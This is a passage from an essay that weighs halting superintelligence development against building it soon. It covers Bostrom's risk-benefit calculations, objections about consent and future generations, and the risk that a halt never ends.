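This holds for any p below about 97%. But the comparison is between building superintelligence at once and never building it, while supporters of a halt propose to build it later and more safely. Bostrom's further models include this option, and under many assumptions the best course in them is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That is closer to Plan A, which stops at expert-level models, than to a halt that begins now.

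A rough calculation shows that the length of a sensible halt depends mostly on how quickly it makes AI safer, which nobody knows. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year. If superintelligence would save all of them, waiting another year benefits those now living if it lowers the risk from AI, p, by more than 0.75% of (1 − p). Suppose p is 20% today. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about ten years, until p has fallen to 7%. If research removes only 3% of it each year, they shouldn't wait at all.

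Seven per cent is an extraordinary risk to accept. No regulator would license a power station with a 7% chance of killing everyone in the country. The risk is acceptable in this calculation because the calculation counts only people alive now, as Bostrom's paper does, and assumes enormous benefits. In an earlier paper that counted future generations, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Parents who care about what happens to their grandchildren can reject a 7% risk without accepting that argument.

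Another objection to the comparison with surgery is that a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company or government that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would rather live an ordinary lifespan than gamble. A public vote of the kind the *Statement on Superintelligence* implies would partly meet this objection. Critics can also question the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 healthy years to the average life, the same inequality becomes (1 − p) × 60 > 40, and building it at once increases expected years of life only if p is below a third.

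Alexander compares the risk that delay removes with the risk it adds. As alignment research continues, the danger from AI falls, but the accumulated danger from disasters AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, rises. Alexander guesses that another year of waiting will start to add more risk than it removes after decades, not centuries. Plan A gives people most of AI's medical benefits in the 2030s, so the harm from delay counts mainly against Plan S.

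### The risk of never resuming

A halt could also outlast its purpose. Some supporters would welcome this, and Alexander's options for a long pause include efforts to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. In 2013, Bostrom counted permanent stagnation, along with extinction, as an existential catastrophe because people would lose most of what their future could have contained.

Several things could prevent development from resuming. Scientists might never reach a broad consensus, since a few respected experts can nearly always find a reason for doubt. The agencies enforcing the ban would depend on it for their budgets and their staff's careers. Either superpower could veto resumption to preserve an arrangement that suited it. And after 40 years without frontier research, few people could still produce the evidence for resuming.

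The record of treaties suggests that a halt is more likely to collapse too early than to last too long. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. But if the yearly risk is 1%, low enough for the agreement to protect the world for decades, that chance rises to 37%. The more durable governments make a halt, the more they need a planned way to end it.

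If the ban had an automatic end date, every developer could prepare for that day, and the ban would expire even if nobody knew how to make AI safe. Regular reviews would be safer. Every five years, for example, the authority could list the evidence it still lacked and the research it would fund to get it, while the ban stayed in force. A government that wanted to keep the ban for reasons other than safety would then have to explain those reasons publicly, and researchers would know what they had to show.
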